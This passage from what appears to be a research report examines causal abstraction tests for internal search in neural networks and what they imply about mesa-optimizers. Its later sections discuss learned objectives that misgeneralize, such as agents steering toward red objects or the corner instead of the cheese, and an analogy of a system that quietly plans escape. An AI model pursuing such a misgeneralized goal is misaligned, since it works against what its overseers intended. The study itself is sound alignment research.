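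Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X + Y + Z, each from 1 to 10. They could find the three numbers stored separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum X + Y matched better than the other two-number sums, but only partially. They concluded that a layer can hold different quantities for different inputs.

One remedy is a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and uses a different causal model for each. In one group, the layer might hold X + Y, and in another it might still hold Z by itself. The trivial model, in which the layer already holds the final total, is always available as a fallback. Swapping the total always gives the answer this model predicts, but that gives no evidence about the intermediate steps. A combined model is therefore scored on both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength,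 which is the share of inputs that don't need the trivial model.

They assign inputs to models with a greedy algorithm:

1. For each candidate model, swap its variable between every two inputs in both directions. Give the pair a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two swaps match.
2. Rank the inputs by the total weight of their pairs.
3. Add inputs to a group from the top of the ranking, as long as the average weight within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
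4. Assign the largest group found to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat.
5. Give any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

On the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90% and above. A second task was to determine the truth value of 64 short logical formulas. When Pîslar and colleagues required a perfect IIA, single models covered about half of the formulas or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every candidate covered all the formulas by itself, so a score of around 80% couldn't be used to choose between them.

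For a search network, the candidate models could be a forward frontier, a backward labelling and a finished answer, with the finished answer as the trivial model. The method might show that the network answers one-hop problems immediately and searches on longer ones. But it scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, so if the network searches on 80% of graphs, the method leaves out the 32% of all pairs that combine a search graph with a shortcut graph. It also assumes that the network switches between procedures. If the network adds their results together, the causal model needs a weighted sum, like the one for the lists of who loves what.

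### Finding inputs that agree under swaps

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a single causal model and look for the inputs on which it works. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swapping any one variable's value between them, in either direction, gives the same output in the network as in the causal model. If every pair in a subset is interchange-consistent, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network on that subset, at least for swaps of one variable at a time.

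Geiger and colleagues had already searched for such subsets in BERT in 2021, but they excluded an input if even one swap failed. Li and colleagues require only 98% of the pairs in a subset to be consistent. They first discard inputs that the network answers incorrectly. They then grow a subset from each of the ten inputs with the most consistent partners, adding one input at a time, and keep the largest subset. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

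The size of the largest subset separates the two networks with an IIA of 82% very clearly. Among 1,000 graphs, the network that searches on 80% has a fully consistent subset of 800. If the other network's errors are independent, two graphs are consistent with probability 0.82² = 0.67. The expected number of fully consistent subsets of m graphs is then

C(1000, m) × 0.67^(m(m−1)/2)

where C(1000, m) is the number of ways to choose m graphs from 1,000. This falls below 1 at m = 25, so the largest subset should have about 24 graphs.

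In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C". They looked for the final answer at an intermediate location and got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The inputs split into two subsets by whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so the location seems to hold C rather than the final answer.

The mixture arithmetic roughly predicts the 78%. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, "A and B" is false for 75% of inputs. Two random inputs then fall in the same subset 62.5% of the time. If those pairs always match and the others match half the time, the IIA is 81%. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure to separate A from B, and concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

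High scores within a subset can be trivial, though. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so no swap within that subset should change it. The same problem affects an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that looked for a variable representing a city's language. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Replacing English with English shouldn't change the answer, and Li and colleagues conclude that the variable doesn't represent language in general. For search, a consistent subset should count only if it contains many swaps that change the algorithm's answer.

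### When the groups fit the data too closely

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 graphs into two groups, so you can always raise the score by leaving out the failures. Even the network with random errors would seem to search perfectly on its best 24 graphs.

A subset should therefore be much larger than chance would produce. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) made this comparison for BERT. It used about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples in the dataset, and found consistent subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would have been less than 10⁻⁸. The largest subset also had a recognizable theme, since it used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "pug" for "dog").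 This is strong evidence for a partial abstraction, but the largest subset contains less than 4% of the examples. Geiger, Richardson and Potts note that their search may have missed larger ones.

A grouping that beats chance may still fail on new inputs. To test whether it extends to them, you need a rule that assigns each graph to a group before you run any swaps on it, such as "the network searches when the answer is at least three hops away." A list of the 800 graphs that worked can't classify new ones. As with a schedule, you would then test the rule on new graphs and report the share it selects along with the IIA. This is much more practical than statistically correcting for having chosen the best of so many possible groupings.

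Li and colleagues did something similar with ten-item lists in which the model had to find who filled which container. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with the hypothesis that the model retrieves the answer by position. A classifier given only the queried item's position selected inputs where that item was in one of the first three positions or the last, and interchange intervention accuracy on those inputs was 90%. Another classifier, which used features of the network's activations, raised this to 98%. The position rule is less accurate but much easier to understand. A classifier that uses activations might also select inputs that are nearly identical inside the network, so that swapping activations between them changes very little.

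Pîslar and colleagues could include every possible input in their analysis because their tasks had only 1,000 and 64. A search network could be given millions of different graphs, so a combined causal model of it would need a separate test on new graphs.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

If we discard incorrect answers before looking for groups, we can't find a search whose result the network computes but doesn't output. The original look-ahead study of Leela's chess network also used only puzzles that the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined puzzles that it got wrong.

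They extended a technique called the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if all the layers after a given one contributed nothing. They call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. After applying the original study's filters, they had 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played, which showed that it could continue the solution.

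The original study's tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching still had the largest effect at the square where the player's next move would land, and the single attention weight linking this square to the first move's landing square also still mattered most. A probe identified the later move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

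In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward block could have displaced it. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Leela has a separate output that predicts who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

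Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves affect king safety and threats. In later layers, these moves increasingly protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They then added a vector to the activations at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

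This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that *no* layer had solved. Aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles, so making the network more aggressive should help even when it hasn't already found the solution. Sandmann and colleagues also say they don't know exactly how the network implements the preference.

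Look-ahead may not be the only source of the dropped solutions. The researchers selected forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the one attention weight displaced the correct move in only 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other connections were enough to keep it first.

The last layer still makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, while the version without the last layer was rated 1670. The training objective doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. Leela learns to imitate the results of an external search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. They think such positions probably never came up in training, so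 the network applied a preference that usually works.

### Claims about a component and claims about the network

The chess experiments support the claim that the middle layers look ahead and that the result influences the move. That holds for both solved and forgotten puzzles. The stronger claim that the network *plays* the move its look-ahead supports fails on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which are 27% of the two sets combined. (That percentage describes selected puzzles and not ordinary games.)

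A test of a claim about a component should measure the component's result before another part of the network can override it. In a search network, you could swap the frontier and use the logit lens to see which candidate scores highest at a middle layer. If that candidate changes as predicted but the final answer doesn't, the component may still be searching. The search algorithm would then be a partial abstraction, covering only part of the computation.

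A causal model of the whole network also needs a variable for the competing heuristic and a rule for combining it with the search result. In the example with x and y, you can't predict the answer just from knowing that the search contributes +2 or −2, because the heuristic might contribute 1 or 3. You can estimate the heuristic's contribution only from inputs on which it disagrees with the search. If the network might favor candidates with few incoming edges, these inputs are graphs where the reachable candidate has more incoming edges than the other.

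## What a verified search algorithm says about mesa-optimizers

If a network passes these tests on new graphs as well as old ones, and no later layer overrides the result, we could say that it runs a search algorithm. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is a stronger claim, and calling it dangerous is stronger still.

### The three parts of the definition

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, an optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that do well on a training objective. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective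 inside it is the mesa-objective.

A system counts as an optimizer because of the algorithm it runs internally, not just because it gets good results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Causal abstraction is therefore a natural way to test whether a system is an optimizer.

The definition has three parts, and two of the algorithms in this report meet them to different degrees.

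| Part | Breadth-first search for a node named in the input | Value iteration with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Space of options | Paths from the root | Moves available in each state |
| Internal objective | "Is this node x?", where x comes from the input | A reward for each state, which the network's own weights compute |
| Selection by that objective | Stops at x, but explores in the same order whatever the target is | Prefers the move with the highest value |

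The breadth-first search fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer only loosely. Its objective scores each node yes or no and changes when the input names a different node. Saying that the network's own objective is to find whatever node the input names would only restate the task.

Value iteration with a learned reward has all three parts. The value iteration network comes close, but Tamar and colleagues built the search into it, and training sets only the rewards and transitions. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar planning network as an optimizer "by design". The value iteration network isn't evidence that training produces search on its own, but it could still learn the wrong reward.

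### From search to risk

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a wrong objective with an agent rewarded for reaching a door. The doors are red in every training maze, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the agent could learn either. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent with the second objective will skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, also notes that the two objectives have to agree only on the training data.

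To get from "this network runs a search" to "this network is a risky optimizer", you need at least four more premises:

1. The search controls the network's output.
2. The objective is the network's own, and the network doesn't just read it from the input.
3. The search still works on new inputs.
4. The objective differs from the one people intended.

Passing an interchange test directly supports the first premise, because the test requires that swapping the search state change the final answer. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network can fail this test even when its look-ahead is real.

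The second premise is harder to test. If the network's weights fix the objective, it is the same in every run, so an interchange has no different value to copy in. For example, you could swap the location of a red object between two mazes, but not a preference for red. Testing for a fixed preference requires changing the weights or building artificial activations.

*Searching for Goals* tried both approaches on an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. Probes for likely goals did no better on the agent's activations than on its raw observations, and adding the probe vectors to the activations didn't redirect the agent. *Searching for Goals* then fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights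 made the original agent do as well as the copies on the new rewards. The post interprets this as strengthening particular reflexes, since each set of weights seemed tied to one goal. So successfully changing an agent's goal isn't evidence that it runs a search.

You can test the third premise by repeating the swaps on new kinds of input, though the results cover only the kinds you try. If the search breaks down, the network may still fail, but it won't competently pursue the wrong goal.

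Hubinger and colleagues also give a general reason to expect search in varied environments. Suppose training can spend P units of effort on N situations that each need a different policy. If it spends f(x) of this on building a search that does x units of work whenever it runs, each situation gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 100 and a search takes 60 units to build and does 10 units of work in each situation, then two situations get 50 units each without the search and 30 with it. Twenty situations get 5 units each without it and 12 with it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it can't predict whether a particular network will keep searching.

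An interchange test alone can't establish the fourth premise. In the red-door mazes, value iteration toward doors and value iteration toward red things compute the same value map, so they predict the same result for every swap between training mazes and must have the same IIA. To separate them, you need mazes where the doors aren't red, and a statement of what people wanted that comes from outside the network.

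### Exchanging only the goal

A more specific test copies the part of the network that holds the current goal and leaves the rest of the search state alone. Take the joined tree, in which r leads to both chains:

r → a → b → c → x and r → e → f → h → y

Suppose a network has finished value iteration with x as the goal. You copy in the goal variable from a run where the goal was y, keep the old value map, and let the network continue. With γ = 0.9, value iteration predicts:

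| Sweeps after the exchange | Value of a | Value of e | Best move from r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.729 | 0 | a |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0.729 | e |

The first sweep sets y to 1 and x to 0, and both changes then move back one edge per sweep, so under value iteration the best move changes only after a delay. If the network switches to e immediately, the copied part probably contained a finished move as well as a goal. If it never switches, it may not use that part as its goal, or it may have another copy of the goal elsewhere. Copying the value map too would hide this difference in timing, because the best move would then change immediately under value iteration as well.

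A forward breadth-first search should react differently. Exchanging its target shouldn't change any frontier, only which node ends the search.

The closest real experiment is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, always in the top-right corner area during training. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, that track where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes, then checked the network's preferred move at squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

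Two cheese locations can require the same move, so the 40% isn't a success rate. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location. These results are good evidence for a goal variable that you can partly control, but the study doesn't identify a search algorithm that uses it.

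In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes goal exchange as a safety method. People would find the search inside an AI system and point it at a goal they have chosen. One objection is that efficient searches depend on heuristics made for one goal. If you told the chess program Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, its estimates of who is winning would no longer help, and you would have to recompute its endgame tables. Wentworth answers that some heuristics depend only on the environment. For example, straight-line distance can guide a maze search to any destination.

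The objection means that a network could search and still do badly after a test exchanges its goal, because its heuristics still guide it toward the old one.

### Does the Sokoban network qualify?

The researchers who study the Sokoban network have called it a mesa-optimizer since 2024. *Pacing Outside the Box*, which announced their open-source version, presented it as the first "clear-cut example" of one. The evidence then was mostly behavioral. The agent solved more levels when it had extra time to think, and it often walked in circles before starting, apparently to gain time. One commenter asked whether the agent was using the extra steps to search or just to process the current board further.

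The researchers later found the stored paths and the rules for extending them, which answer much of that objection. Taufeeque and colleagues now say their work settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They specify "agentic" to exclude transformers that fit a regression to the examples in their input, a process other researchers had described as mesa-optimization.

The network clearly has a space of options, the competing paths, and selects among them. The evidence that it has an objective is weaker. Some channels represent the targets, but the network prefers shorter paths because of how it builds them, not because it stores a score. The conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) list "sort of a value function" among the findings. Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if an objective can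 be partly built into the selection process, but doubtful if "explicitly represented" means a separate score for each plan.

Even if "mesa-optimizer" is the right label for a network, studying that network may teach us little about dangerous goals. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a report on an early experiment from the same line of research, makes this point about a simpler network. That network can connect any two points in a maze, so it is "technically a learned optimizer", but its range of goals is too narrow to teach us much about more capable systems.

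The Sokoban network chooses among moves on a small board, while Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world. The Sokoban results do show that ordinary reward training can produce a search that nobody programmed, but they give no reason to think that learned objectives are usually harmful.

### Wrong goals without search

Other researchers think the focus on search is misplaced. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads. It could learn a few fixed rules, such as firing one thruster harder when the red ground is to the left. If the pads are later blue and a crater is red, the lander will steer competently to the crater without comparing plans. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* adds that people may not qualify as mesa-optimizers either,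 because most of what they do doesn't involve scoring options against an explicit objective.

Hubinger replied that cases like the lander are possible, but that a system probably needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. He said he was quite uncertain about this. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable a collection of heuristics can become.

A system also doesn't have to search all the time. A comment on the second post compares three prisoners. One plans an escape every waking moment, one never does, and one spends an hour a day on it. The third lives almost exactly like the second, but the guards should worry about him almost as much as about the first. Similarly, an algorithm that matches a network on only 4% of inputs could still be the most important thing to know about the network if the stakes are high on those inputs.

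Researchers can learn useful things about a model's goals without first finding a search algorithm in it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

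But behavior alone is limited evidence of an agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its purposes. Looking inside the network also helps. The cheese-maze network often went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese, and Mini and colleagues could use the 11 channels to influence where it went.

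### Why a failed match doesn't rule out search

Passing a causal abstraction test supports the claim that a network runs one specific algorithm on the inputs tested. If the network fails, that is evidence against only that algorithm under the alignments tried, and the network could still be searching in many other ways.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that, in a maze without loops, seems to start from the dead ends and fill each one back to a junction until only the path from start to end is left. This network would fail a test for a frontier that spreads outward from the start. The post inferred the procedure from plots of the network's output at each step, and it turned out to be a known maze-solving method. The Sokoban network would probably also fail a test for any single textbook algorithm, because it combines several methods.

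Large models may be messier still. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. The post therefore predicts a collection of heuristics with some search-like abilities rather than a clean tree search. *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests looking for the separate steps of a search instead of the whole process.

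Another option is to define search by what it does. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth counts any process as search if it takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. A goal exchange tests for this ability more directly than a match to breadth-first search does, although a lookup table of plans could also pass if you tried only a few goals.

A test for one search algorithm can provide much stronger evidence when a network passes than when it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that you think a network is equally likely to search or not. The test detects 20% of networks that search, because the rest use other algorithms, and wrongly passes 1% of those that don't. A pass raises the probability of search from 50% to 95%, but a failure lowers it only to 45%. If you used a set of tests that detected 90% of searching networks, with the same 1% error rate, a failure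 on all of them would lower the probability to 9%. To know that the tests were that sensitive, you would have to try them on similar networks built to search in many different ways.
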